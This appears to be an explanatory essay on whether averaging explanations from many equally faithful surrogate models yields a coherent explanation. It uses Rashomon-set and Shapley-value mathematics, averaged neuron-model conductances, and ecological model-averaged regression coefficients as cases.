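# Averaging explanations from many equally faithful surrogate models

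## Why equally good surrogates disagree, and what it means to combine their explanations

A surrogate is a simple model trained to reproduce the outputs of a more complex one, such as a neural network or a commercial scoring system whose owner keeps its workings secret. The surrogate is usually something a person can read to learn about the complex model, such as a weighted sum of the inputs or a short decision tree. LIME, a widely used surrogate tool, fits a small linear model around a single prediction and presents the weights as the explanation.

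Many different surrogates often imitate the same system about equally well but explain it differently, so analysts commonly fit several and merge their explanations by averaging, voting or combining rankings. The merged explanation can look more trustworthy because it draws on more models, but it can also describe a model that nobody would accept as an imitation of the system. Whether this happens depends on some simple mathematics and on what the analyst wants the explanation to describe.

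### Faithfulness

Faithfulness, also called fidelity, is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it imitates. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures it as an R², which is one minus the ratio of the average squared gap between the network's and surrogate's outputs to the variance of the network's outputs. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the network's average output.

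A surrogate can be highly faithful to a model and still describe the world poorly. In one of Eshbaugh's experiments, a neural network predicted medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.87, and a linear model fitted directly to the same data reached 0.78. A linear surrogate of the network matched the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92 but predicted the actual costs with an R² of only 0.67, worse than the directly fitted linear model. Eshbaugh attributes the network's advantage to the part of its behaviour that the surrogate missed.

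Much of the research on combining explanations uses models fitted to data instead of surrogates of a network. The same mathematics applies, with the recorded outcome in place of the network's output, but the explanation should then be true of the data rather than the network.

### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models "giving about the same minimum error rate" (quoted in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, 2025). The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of one encounter.

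*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines the idea formally as the Rashomon set. Given a class of models, a reference model, a loss (a number for how wrong a prediction is, such as the squared error) and a tolerance ε, the set contains every model in the class whose expected loss exceeds the reference model's by at most ε. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler version, which contains every model whose average loss on the data is at most ε. For surrogates, the loss is the gap between the surrogate's output and the output of the system it imitates.

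The definition applies directly to surrogates. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They could not inspect the model, so they fitted a flexible class of models to predict its scores, then computed the most and the least that any good imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. They state that this conclusion assumes at least one good imitation in their class relies on those variables to the same degree as COMPAS does.

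A member is a model in the Rashomon set, or in the sample of that set whose explanations an analyst combines. According to Laberge and colleagues, computing the whole set is intractable except for linear models with squared loss, so most analysts work with the models they have trained.

### Attributions and Shapley values

An attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one output. The best-known attribution is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory and is usually computed with the SHAP software. Starting with no features known, the features are revealed one at a time, and the Shapley value of feature i is the change in the prediction when i is revealed, averaged over every possible order. In symbols, it is the average of v(S with i) − v(S), where S is the set of features revealed before i and v(S) is the prediction when only the features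 in S are known.

The definition doesn't specify what value should replace an unknown feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that this choice can change the attributions even when the model and the prediction stay the same. Its example is the model f = x1 · x2 at the input (1, 1). If the replacement values come from the reference input (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. If they come from (1, 0), x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1.

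There are two main conventions for filling in unknown features when computing Shapley values. Interventional Shapley values take them from a background sample and ignore any link to the known features. Conditional (or observational) values use what usually accompanies the known features in the data. The two agree in general only when the features are independent. For a linear model, a feature's interventional value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) starts from this formula.

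### Why matching outputs does not settle the mechanism

Faithfulness constrains a surrogate's outputs only on the inputs used to measure it. An attribution depends on how the function behaves when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, and the measured inputs may include no such cases. Two functions can agree on every row of a data set and have quite different slopes at those points.

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured this disagreement in models fitted to three data sets on credit and insurance risk. For each data set, they kept the best 36 of 1,224 trained models and separately trained the best configuration 100 times, changing only the random seed. They computed Shapley values for 1,000 people and compared the models in pairs. The probability that two models disagreed on a person's three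 most important features, signs included, was above 35% in every setting and above 50% in two thirds of them. On the credit card data, with a background drawn from the data, two of the 36 best models gave opposite signs to at least one of the top five features 54.9% of the time, compared with 9.3% when only the seed varied.

Agreement on a prediction was not a reliable sign of agreement on its explanation. On two of the three data sets, the correlation between uncertainty about a prediction and agreement on its explanation was close to zero. Brunet and colleagues proved, for linear models with a ridge penalty (a charge for large weights), that the range of weights a feature can take within the Rashomon set widens as its correlation with another feature grows.

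*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats every explanation as a surrogate that must answer a stated set of questions about a system. It calls this task identifiable, in the statistical sense, when exactly one candidate makes the fewest errors. In its smallest example, two internal nodes, A and B, both copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The system still reproduces X when either node alone is switched off, so the explanations "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it" all fit the observed behaviour perfectly. Preferring the smallest explanation does not help, because A and B are interchangeable and any criterion that treats them evenly will rank them equally.

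Interventions do distinguish these explanations. If we force A to 1 while X is 0, the real system outputs 1, but the explanation that leaves A out predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the explanation that leaves B out, so only the explanation that includes both remains. The right interventions are obvious in this example, but finding them in a large network is an open problem.

Explanations can disagree even when all of them are faithful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. The paper's remedy is to specify during training which concepts a model may use and how attribution works. Most people explaining a finished system cannot do that, so they combine explanations instead.

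### Ways of combining explanations

The aggregate is the single explanation that results from combining the members' explanations. The common recipes are these:

- Mean: average each feature's attribution over the members.
- Mean rank: rank the features by importance within each member, then average the ranks.
- Majority vote: keep whatever more than half of the members agree on.
- Unanimity: keep only what every member agrees on.
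- Choosing one member: report that member's explanation and drop the others.
- Explaining the average model: average the members' outputs into one model and explain that.

Researchers have used or argued for several ways of combining surrogate models. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) averages the attributions from a nearest-neighbour model, a random forest and a neural network, and considers it an advantage that strongly opposed signs cancel. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* (2021) reruns LIME on resampled data and orders the features by mean rank. Laberge and colleagues argue for unanimity, which produces a partial ranking with gaps where the models conflict. When models conflict in their predictions, a standard remedy is to average their outputs. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) treats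 the average over the whole Rashomon set as the ideal that any smaller collection approximates.

### Two inputs that are always equal

Suppose a data set holds the same quantity in two columns, so that x1 = x2 in every row, and the system being imitated outputs that quantity. Surrogate A outputs x1, surrogate B outputs x2, and their average outputs 0.5 x1 + 0.5 x2. All three reproduce the system perfectly on every row, so no measure of faithfulness on this data can distinguish them. Their outputs differ when somebody changes one column but not the other.

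| Model | Change if both inputs rise by 1 | Change if only x1 rises by 1 | Change if only x2 rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raising x1 alone by 1 moves the real system's output by 1 if the system uses only x1, and by 0 if it uses only x2, so the average's prediction of 0.5 is wrong in both cases. If the system uses both inputs equally, the average is exactly right, and A and B are both wrong. More generally, let the system put weight w on x1 and 1 − w on x2, with w between 0 and 1. All such systems give the same outputs on the data. The average misses the true effect of x1 by |w − 0.5|, which is at most 0.5, while A misses it by 1 − w, which can be as much as 1.

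This is the best case for averaging as a hedge, but it also shows the drawback. Suppose the analyst knows that the system reads exactly one of columns A and B, but has no idea which. Picking one at random gives the right answer half the time and an error of 1 otherwise, so the expected squared error is 0.5. The average always has an error of 0.5, which lowers the squared error to 0.25, but it is never right. It may suit someone who needs a decent numerical guess, but not someone who needs to know which column to repair.

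Despite the ambiguity, raising both inputs together by 1 raises the output by 1 in every model in the table, and the data support this.

Changing the attribution method can hide the disagreement without resolving it. At the input (1, 1), with an average of 0 in both columns, interventional Shapley values are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.5, 0.5) for their average, in line with the weights. Conditional values are (0.5, 0.5) for all three, because knowing either column reveals the other. Chen and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a linear model of mortality trained on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference from health survey data. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit under conditional values because it correlates with the inputs. It received none under interventional values. They recommend interventional values for explaining a particular model and conditional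 values for studying the process behind the data.

An input with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 never occurs in this data, so the models' outputs there don't matter if the goal is only to predict on similar data. But people often want explanations because they intend to change something, and changing one column creates such an input.

### Coherence, membership and contradiction

An aggregate is coherent if it is the correct explanation of at least one model that meets the same error tolerance as the members. Coherence depends on the class of models, the loss and the tolerance, all of which the analyst chooses.

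A coherent aggregate can still be wrong about the imitated system, but checking coherence can rule out some wrong explanations. If the system belongs to the chosen class, it has zero imitation error and so lies in the Rashomon set. The right explanation is then the explanation of some model in that set, so an incoherent aggregate must be wrong. If the system is too complex for the class, which is the usual reason for building a surrogate, no surrogate's explanation is exactly right, and coherence means only that the aggregate is as defensible as any single surrogate's explanation.

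Any aggregate explanation can be checked in three ways. The first is whether it is coherent, meaning true of some valid model. The second is whether that model is one of those whose explanations were combined. The third is whether the aggregate contradicts those models. Small numerical differences from them are unavoidable and harmless, so contradiction here means being wrong about something qualitative in those models, such as the sign of a feature's effect, whether the feature matters at all, or which of two features matters more.

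The answers to these questions can differ. Among all linear models, the mean of A and B is coherent, since 0.5 x1 + 0.5 x2 is a perfect imitation, but that model is neither A nor B. The mean also contradicts both members, because it implies that both inputs matter, which is false of A and of B. Choosing A gives an aggregate that is coherent and belongs to a member but contradicts B. Unanimity contradicts no member, by construction, but with only two members, the statements they share may still be false of a third valid model that nobody trained.

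### When a mean is safe

The mean of the members' attributions is guaranteed to be coherent if the explanation is linear in the model and the set of valid models is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its elements.

Let h1, …, hM be the members, h̄ the average model (h1 + … + hM)/M, and φ(h) the explanation of a model h at a given input. Linearity requires φ(h̄) to equal the average of φ(h1), …, φ(hM). Shapley values satisfy this, provided every member gets the same background sample and the same treatment of unknown features. They are calculated by taking differences between model outputs and averaging over feature orders and background inputs, so it makes no difference whether one averages over models before or after these operations. Averaging the members' Shapley values therefore gives the correct attribution for the average model.

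It remains to show that h̄ is a valid model. Suppose the class is closed under averaging, so that h̄ belongs to it, and suppose the loss is convex in the prediction. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. The loss of h̄ is therefore at most the average of the members' losses. Each member's loss is at most ε, so the loss of h̄ is too, and h̄ lies in the Rashomon set. The same argument works for unequal weights, which makes the set convex. With squared error and two members predicting p and q for a true value y, one can check it by hand:

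((p + q)/2 − y)² = ½(p − y)² + ½(q − y)² − ¼(p − q)²

The average model performs better than its members do on average, and the gain grows with their disagreement. Together, the two steps imply that the mean attribution is the correct explanation of a valid model.

Linear regression with squared loss meets both conditions. Laberge and colleagues explain that its Rashomon set is an ellipsoid in the space of weights, and *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) notes that the set is convex whenever the loss is convex in the parameters. For linear models, averaging the weights gives the same predictions as averaging the outputs. This is not true of neural networks. A set of good parameter values can also easily be non-convex, as it is for some model neurons in biology. Two copies of one network with their hidden units in a different order compute the same function, but averaging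 their weights position by position generally produces a different function.

Several common practices break linearity. Many reports rank features by the absolute size of their attributions. If a feature has attribution +1 in one member and −1 in another, the mean absolute size is 1, but the average model gives the feature 0. Ranks and votes also break linearity, as does rescaling each member's attributions to a common length, which *Beyond single-model XAI* does before averaging. For members with attributions (3, 0) and (0, 1), the average model has (1.5, 0.5), but rescaling each to length 1 first gives a mean of (0.5, 0.5). Such aggregates may still be coherent, since the two conditions are sufficient and not necessary, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

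The loss may also be non-convex, as it is when it counts classification errors. Suppose three cases all have the label "positive", and a model predicts "positive" when its score is above zero. One member scores them −3, 1 and 1, and another scores them 1, −3 and 1, so each makes one mistake. The average scores are −1, −1 and 1, which gives two mistakes. With a tolerance of one error in three, the average of these two valid members is therefore not valid.

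If the analyst in the duplicated-column example admits only models that read a single feature, A and B both qualify, but their average reads two features and falls outside the class, even though its loss is zero. No model in the class has attributions of (0.5, 0.5), so the mean is incoherent. Enlarging the class is reasonable if the restriction was only there to keep the surrogates short. If the restriction reflects something known about the system, for instance that its software reads one field, enlarging the class discards the knowledge that rules out the mean. The better report is then the pair of alternatives, "x1 or x2, and the data do not determine which". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the same for its two nodes when only observational data are available.

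Restrictions on the number of features are common because short models are easier to read. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, study one such class, in which a model adds up a separate step-shaped curve for each feature and is penalized for every step. When the step positions are fixed, the loss is convex, and so is the Rashomon set. They approximate this set with an ellipsoid and build a separate one for each arrangement of steps. The mean of models that share an arrangement stays in the Rashomon set because the set for that arrangement is convex. A mean across arrangements generally has more steps than the models it averages, and the added penalty can push its loss over the tolerance.

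Even a coherent mean depends on which surrogates the analyst happened to train. Two copies of A and one of B average to 2/3 x1 + 1/3 x2, which fits the data as perfectly as the even split. Banerjee and colleagues make the same point about predictions, noting that two small ensembles drawn independently from one training procedure can give a borderline case different labels.

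## A model neuron built from average parameters

Averaging explanations is safe when the set of valid models is convex, and simulated nerve cells show what can happen when it is not. The parameters of these simulations represent physical quantities that a physiologist can measure. As with surrogates, many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour, and researchers have often averaged them into one.

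A conductance measures how easily one kind of ion passes through a cell's membrane. A conductance-based model of a neuron needs a value for each conductance, and measured values vary widely from animal to animal. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, measured three potassium conductances of one identified neuron in 22 preparations from the crab *Cancer borealis*. For each conductance, the largest value was roughly three to four times the smallest. Modellers usually use the means of such measurements and, if the model behaves wrongly, adjust the parameters within the measured range.

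### 164 neurons and their mean

Golowasch and colleagues tested this practice on simulated neurons, so measurement error could not explain any failure. Their model had one sodium, one calcium and three potassium conductances, plus a small fixed leak. They built 2,000 versions by drawing the five conductances at random from wide ranges, such as 0 to 800 mS/cm² (millisiemens per square centimetre) for sodium. Some versions were silent, some fired steadily, and others fired in bursts of one or more spikes, which are brief voltage pulses that travel along a neuron's axon.

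In 164 versions of the model neuron, each burst had exactly one spike. These versions correspond to the equally faithful surrogate models, and the one-spike requirement corresponds to the error tolerance. Golowasch and colleagues averaged each of the five conductances over the 164 versions and simulated a neuron with the average values. It fired three spikes per burst.

| Neuron (conductances in mS/cm²) | Sodium | Delayed-rectifier potassium | Calcium | A-type potassium | Calcium-activated potassium | Spikes per burst |
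|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 400 | 20 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 250 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 50 | 20 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 250 | 1 |
| Member 3 | 50 | 100 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 250 | 1 |
| Mean of all 164 members | 283 | 38 | 3.45 | 26.2 | 146 | 3 |

Choosing parameters near the mean did not reliably produce a one-spike burster. Golowasch and colleagues drew 500 more neurons from the ellipse within one standard deviation of the mean, allowing for the covariances between conductances. Only 28% of them were one-spike bursters, compared with 8% of the original random draws.

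The mean neuron lacks the one property all 164 members were chosen for, so it is not a valid model. It still fires in bursts, though, and would have qualified if bursting had been the only criterion.

### The L-shaped region

Two of the five conductances explain almost all of this. To fire a second spike within a burst, the neuron needs enough sodium current to produce the spike and enough current through the delayed rectifier, the potassium conductance that brings the voltage back down after the previous spike. If either conductance is low, the neuron fires a single spike.

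Suppose for simplicity that "low" means below a fixed threshold for each conductance. On a plot with sodium on the horizontal axis and the delayed rectifier on the vertical axis, the neurons with low sodium fill a vertical strip along the left edge. Those with a low delayed rectifier fill a horizontal strip along the bottom, and together the strips form an L. Each strip is convex, but the L is not, because a straight line between the far ends of its arms passes outside it.

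Members 1 and 3 in the table are on different arms. Their midpoint has a sodium conductance of 225 and a delayed rectifier conductance of 60. Golowasch and colleagues show a neuron with almost the same values of these two conductances, 229 and 60.2, but different values of the other three. That neuron fires more than one spike per burst.

### What histograms hide

Golowasch and colleagues also plotted a histogram of each conductance among the 164 members. Low values were common, but the histograms did not show two separate kinds of neuron. An L-shaped distribution produces this pattern because neurons on the bottom arm can have almost any sodium conductance, while those on the left arm all have little. The sodium histogram therefore has one peak at the low end and a long tail. The same holds for the delayed rectifier.

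A histogram of one conductance does not show which value of the other conductance each value was paired with. Members 1 and 3 have (sodium, delayed rectifier) values of (400, 20) and (50, 100). Swapping their delayed-rectifier values gives (400, 100) and (50, 20) and leaves both histograms unchanged. The pair (50, 20) is member 2, a valid neuron, but (400, 100) has two large conductances, the combination that produces extra spikes. Only a plot of the two conductances together distinguishes the original pairs from the swapped ones.

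Variances and covariances do not solve the problem, because they capture only linear relationships. Golowasch and colleagues point out that averaging can fail even when each parameter has a normal distribution. They recommend measuring several conductances in the same cell and looking at scatter plots. They also suggest that some of modellers' hand-tuning may be correcting for failures of averaging rather than errors in the measurements.

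A later model of another neuron from the same crab ran into a related difficulty. Taylor, Goaillard and Marder (2009), in *How Multiple Conductances Determine Electrophysiological Properties in a Multicompartment Model*, first built a baseline neuron by hand, with most conductances close to measured values. They had to set one potassium conductance at about 40% of its measured value because higher values made the neuron burst by itself, which the isolated cell does not usually do. They suspect that the published recordings came from cells chosen for their large currents, and that perhaps no single cell has all its currents large at once. Even with the lower value, the baseline neuron failed their criteria because it burst too late in the cycle and spiked too slowly.

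### When averaging worked

The same experiment also supports averaging. For neurons with two or more spikes per burst, Golowasch and colleagues found that the mean of all neurons with a given number of spikes fired that same number. The simplified picture explains part of this. Neurons with both conductances above their thresholds fill a rectangle, which is convex, so their mean also has both conductances above threshold and should fire more than one spike. The picture does not explain why the mean fires exactly as many spikes as the neurons averaged.

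Golowasch and colleagues wrote that they did not know how often averaging fails in complex systems. Two decades later, their co-author Marder acknowledged in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (2023) that means often do reflect the individuals behind them. She warned mainly against pooling distinct groups. If half the people in a brain-imaging study activate one area and half activate another, the mean image shows two active areas, although nobody activated both.

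Sorting people into groups would fix the imaging study, but the neurons are harder to sort because the L is a single connected region, whose arms meet at the corner where both conductances are low. An analyst who looked for separate clusters before averaging might find none and average all the neurons together.

### Keeping the whole population

Many neuroscientists responded by giving up the single representative model. *Multiple models to capture the variability in biological neurons and networks* (2011), a review, argues for building a population of models that reproduces the variety in the data, and adds that comparing the models can reveal unsuspected compensation. Jedlicka, Bird and Cuntz (2022), in *Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy*, call this approach population, database or ensemble modelling, and note that researchers also use it for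 heart cells.

In the largest early example, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a circuit instead of a single cell. They ran 20,250,000 versions of a three-neuron circuit that produces a rhythm in the lobster's stomach, varying the strengths of its seven synapses and the properties of its neurons. They accepted a version only if 15 features of its rhythm fell within the ranges they had recorded from 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%. Some had almost the same rhythm despite at least threefold differences in the conductances compared.

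Across the valid circuits, six of the seven synapses took every tested strength, but the other exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of them. That synapse is weak in the real animal too. Mean strengths alone would not have shown that the rhythm constrains this synapse and leaves the others almost free.

Keeping the population of models also let Taylor and colleagues test a hypothesis about why real neurons are reliable. In biological cells, the amounts of messenger RNA for different ion channels rise and fall together, and the hypothesis was that neurons need these correlations to work properly. They generated about 600,000 versions of their neuron and kept the 1,304 that behaved like the real one. These 1,304 did not show the correlations, which suggests that the neuron's electrical behaviour does not require them.

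Scatter plots become less dependable than Golowasch and colleagues hoped when a model has more parameters. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* uses a neural network, trained on simulations, to estimate how probable each parameter setting is given a recording. The researchers applied this method to a 31-parameter model of the crab's version of the stomach circuit. When they drew each parameter independently from its own histogram, the resulting circuits rarely produced the right rhythm. Yet the plots of parameter pairs showed only weak correlations, because each plot mixed circuits with many values of the other 29 parameters. When the researchers fixed those 29 at values from a working circuit, only narrow and often strongly correlated combinations of the remaining two worked.

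They also found a path between two very different valid settings along which the rhythm persisted. Averaging two such settings can still lose the rhythm, because the path can bend away from the straight line between them, where their mean lies.

### Parameters that compensate for one another

In all these models, a change in one parameter can make up for a change in another. The form of this compensation determines whether a model with the average parameters still behaves like the models that were averaged. In *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times*, Brandoit, Ernst and colleagues (2025) summarize a neuron by three numbers that largely determine how it fires. Each number is the combined effect of all the neuron's conductances on one timescale. They write this as d = S·g, where g is the list of conductances, d holds the three numbers,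 and the matrix S records how much each conductance contributes. Since there are more conductances than equations, many lists g give the same d. To generate a population, they draw some of the conductances at random and solve for the rest.

If S is constant, averaging preserves these three numbers, because when S·g₁ = d and S·g₂ = d, the mean of g₁ and g₂ also gives d. The same holds for the duplicated columns in the previous section, where the weights w and 1 − w lie on a straight line. But in the model of the crab's neurons, calcium makes S depend on the conductances, so the valid settings no longer form a flat set. An earlier method that treated S as fixed produced neurons that missed their targets, some of them with clearly abnormal firing. Brandoit and colleagues instead recompute S at each step, and five rounds cut the average error by a factor of 15.

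A surrogate's parameters can also compensate for each other along a curve. Consider a surrogate that multiplies its input x by a and then by b, as a chain of two artificial neurons would. It outputs exactly x both when a = 4 and b = 0.25 and when a = 0.25 and b = 4. Averaging these parameters gives a = b = 2.125, and this surrogate outputs about 4.5x, so it fails in the same way as the three-spike neuron.

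The failure does not necessarily extend to averaged attributions. Both parameter settings compute the same function, so they have the same Shapley value for x, and the mean of those values is correct. The neuron experiment averaged the parameters that produce behaviour, whereas an attribution describes the function's behaviour. The experiment is evidence about what happens when a set of valid models is not convex, but it does not measure how often averaged attributions are wrong.

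Averaging the neurons' outputs instead of their parameters would not have produced a one-spike burst either, because if two neurons spike at different moments, the mean of their voltages has two smaller bumps. Korngreen (2026), in *Neuronal excitability and parameter variability in the Hodgkin-Huxley model*, similarly warns that the average voltage trace of 300,000 versions of the 1952 squid giant axon model is not the response of a neuron with mean parameters. With the 1952 parameters, which are close to the means of his refitted values, the model fires repeatedly under a steady current. But at the current strength for which he reports proportions, 77.7% of the versions fired once and only about 14% fired repeatedly. His population is not a Rashomon set, because he drew each parameter independently from its estimated uncertainty and did not filter the versions for correct behaviour.

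The spread of valid models also means something different for neurons than for surrogates. Animals differ, so a population of neuron models can represent a population of neurons, although Jedlicka and colleagues stress that nobody knows which of the valid models occur in nature. A surrogate imitates one particular system, so the spread among equally faithful surrogates reflects missing information about that system. New conditions can supply some of that information. Alonso and Marder (2019), in *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior*, compared six bursting model neurons with similar activity and up to threefold differences in conductances, and found that they responded very differently to perturbations. Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, found similar divergence when they changed the potassium concentration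 outside simulated cells. The equivalent for surrogates is to test the imitated system on inputs where the surrogates disagree.

Golowasch and colleagues could detect the failure by running the mean neuron and counting its spikes. It is harder to check whether a list of averaged attributions is coherent, because the list can't be run.

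## Averaged regression coefficients in ecology

A linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs, called predictors. The weights, or coefficients, are both the model and its explanation, so an analyst can run a set of averaged coefficients as a model, which is not possible with a list of averaged attributions. Ecologists have been averaging coefficients across competing regressions for more than two decades. The averaged model often predicts well, but ecologists and statisticians disagree about what its coefficients mean.

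Ecologists fit these regressions to field data rather than to another model's outputs, so the explanation should be true of the ecosystem.

### How the averaging works

Field studies often have many candidate predictors and too few observations to show which ones matter. Kenneth Burnham and David Anderson popularized a response to this problem in a textbook first published in 1998. The ecologist fits a separate regression for each subset of the predictors and scores every regression with the Akaike information criterion:

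AIC = −2 log L + 2K

Here L is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the model, and K is the number of estimated parameters. Lower scores are better. Each model gets a weight proportional to exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is the gap between its score and the best score. A model 2 points behind the best gets 37% of the best model's weight, and one 10 points behind gets less than 1%. The models with appreciable weight are analogous to a Rashomon set, although AIC also penalizes extra parameters.

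There are two ways to average a predictor's coefficient. The conditional average uses only the models that contain the predictor and rescales their weights to sum to 1. The full average uses every model and counts the coefficient as zero wherever the predictor is absent.

The practice is still common. In *Long-term decline in above-ground carbon sinks in Brazilian tropical and subtropical forests*, Maia, de Aguiar-Campos and colleagues (2026) used data from 49 forest sites and reported conditional averages over all models within 4 points of the best. In *Multimodel Approaches Are Not the Best Way to Understand Multifactorial Systems*, Bolker (2024) counted about 65,000 Google Scholar results for "multimodel averaging".

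### What a coefficient means when predictors are correlated

In *Model averaging and muddled multimodel inferences*, Cade (2015) urged ecologists to stop averaging coefficients in this way. One of his examples, from Burnham and Anderson's own textbook, used two SAT scores and two high school grades to predict the first-year college grades of 20 students. The coefficient of the SAT mathematics score was 0.0032 when it was the only predictor and 0.0020 when all four were in the model. The weighted average was 0.0024.

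The coefficient changes between models because the predictors are correlated. In a multiple regression, the coefficient of x1 is the slope of the outcome against the part of x1 that the other predictors do not explain. SAT mathematics scores had a standard deviation of 166 points, but only 115 points after Cade removed what the other three predictors could explain. He concluded that a one-unit change in the score means something different in each model, so averaging the coefficients makes no sense.

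For example, let y = x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. A regression on both predictors gives x1 a coefficient of 1. A regression on x1 alone gives it Cov(x1, y)/Var(x1) = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, because the coefficient then includes the part of x2's effect that x1 predicts. The equal-weight average of the two coefficients is 1.4.

Each of the original coefficients has a clear meaning. If x1 rises by 1 and x2 stays fixed, y rises by 1. If we compare cases whose x1 differs by 1 and whose x2 differs as it usually does, y differs by 1.8 on average. The value 1.4 describes neither situation, and would be right only if x2 changed half as much as it usually does.

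As a partial remedy, Cade proposed multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of the part of x1 that the other predictors do not explain, and then averaging. In the example, this standard deviation is 1 when x1 is alone and 0.6 when x2 is present, so the rescaled coefficients are 1.8 and 0.6, and their mean is 1.2. Converted back to the scale of the two-predictor model, this is 1.2/0.6 = 2, which is further from the true effect of 1 than either original coefficient. With the college grades, rescaling also moved the average further from the 0.0020 given by the model with all four predictors, raising it from 0.0024 to 0.0029. Cade described common scaling as necessary but not sufficient, and asked for more testing before anyone used his method routinely.

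### Why the predictions survive

An averaged linear model can predict well even when its coefficients are hard to interpret, because averaging the models' coefficients gives the same predictions as averaging their outputs. Banner and Higgs (2017), in *Considerations for assessing model averaging of regression coefficients*, show that this still holds when the models use different predictors, as long as each omitted predictor is given a coefficient of zero. The convexity argument for a safe mean therefore applies.

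The table adds a third regression, on x2 alone, to the example. The variance of y is 3.6, so an error of 0.36 corresponds to an R² of 0.9.

| Model | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 only | 1.8 | 0 | 0.36 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of "x1 only" and "both" | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Full average of all three | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.016 |
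| Conditional average of all three | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.58 |

The mean of "x1 only" and "both" has an error of 0.09, half the average error of the two models. The full average of all three models has an even smaller error. The conditional average has a larger error than any of the models that went into it, because it averages each coefficient over a different set of models and so is not a weighted average of whole models. With a tolerance of 0.36, the full average is coherent and the conditional average is not. A researcher who reports conditional averages only as effects may never run them as a model, and so may never notice the larger error.

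*Prediction-Powered Linear Regression* (2026) defends averaging because a weighted combination of linear regressions is still linear and therefore still interpretable. This is true of the averaged model, whose coefficient of 1.4 correctly describes how its output responds to x1, but the outcome y changes by 1 for each unit increase in x1.

### The sage-grouse model

Cade's main target was a 2013 study by Rice and colleagues of the greater sage-grouse in northwestern Colorado. They counted the locations of radio-tracked birds in one-kilometre squares and predicted the counts from the proportions of 12 land cover types in each square. They averaged 2,049 models for the breeding season alone.

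The proportions of cover types in a square sum to 1, so more sagebrush means less of something else. No coefficient can describe the effect of increasing one cover type while all the others stay fixed. Cade argued that this made the averaged coefficients unreliable as estimates of the effects of individual cover types.

He also objected to their measure of a predictor's importance, which added up the weights of all the models containing it. Sagebrush scored the maximum of 1.0 because Rice and colleagues had put it in every model, while riparian land (land along rivers) scored 0.74. When Cade divided the averaged coefficients by their standard errors, the order reversed, with 0.80 for sagebrush and 1.28 for riparian land.

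His last objection concerned predictions. The grouse model predicts the logarithm of a quantity closely related to the count, so averaging coefficients isn't the same as averaging predicted counts. If two simple models predict log counts of 0 and 2, their predicted counts are 1 and 7.4, with a mean of 4.2. Averaging the log counts first gives a predicted count of e¹ = 2.7. Dormann, Calabrese and colleagues (2018), in *Supporting information to "Model averaging in ecology"*, agree that the two differ but say the approximation is often acceptable in practice. Averaging on the log scale also doesn't make the model invalid, because the usual loss for count models of this kind is convex in the logarithm, so a full average still fits at least as well as its members do on average.

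Cade did not have the grouse data, so he could not show how much these faults had distorted the results. He simulated similar data instead, and his critics later used the same simulation to argue against him.

### Whether there is one quantity to estimate

Banner and Higgs asked when a coefficient that appears in two models is the same parameter in both. They used data on 96 mammal species to relate brain weight to gestation length. A regression on gestation alone compares mammals of all sizes. Adding body size changes the question to how brain weight varies with gestation among mammals of similar size. Gestation and body size have a correlation of 0.85 on the log scale, and there is no reason to expect the two gestation slopes to be equal.

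They concluded that a coefficient generally keeps its meaning across models only when the predictors are uncorrelated, as in a balanced experiment. Predictors in observational data are rarely uncorrelated. They suspect that people began interpreting averaged coefficients because software already computed them as a shortcut to averaged predictions.

They did not reject averaging in every case, but recommended plotting each model's estimate beside the average before deciding whether to use it. In a study of when the most Weddell seals rest on the ice, the average over eight models put the peak between 16:13 and 17:13, while the single model with all the predictors put it between 16:14 and 17:14. Averaging shifted the range by only a minute and made the result harder to interpret, because the models adjusted for different predictors.

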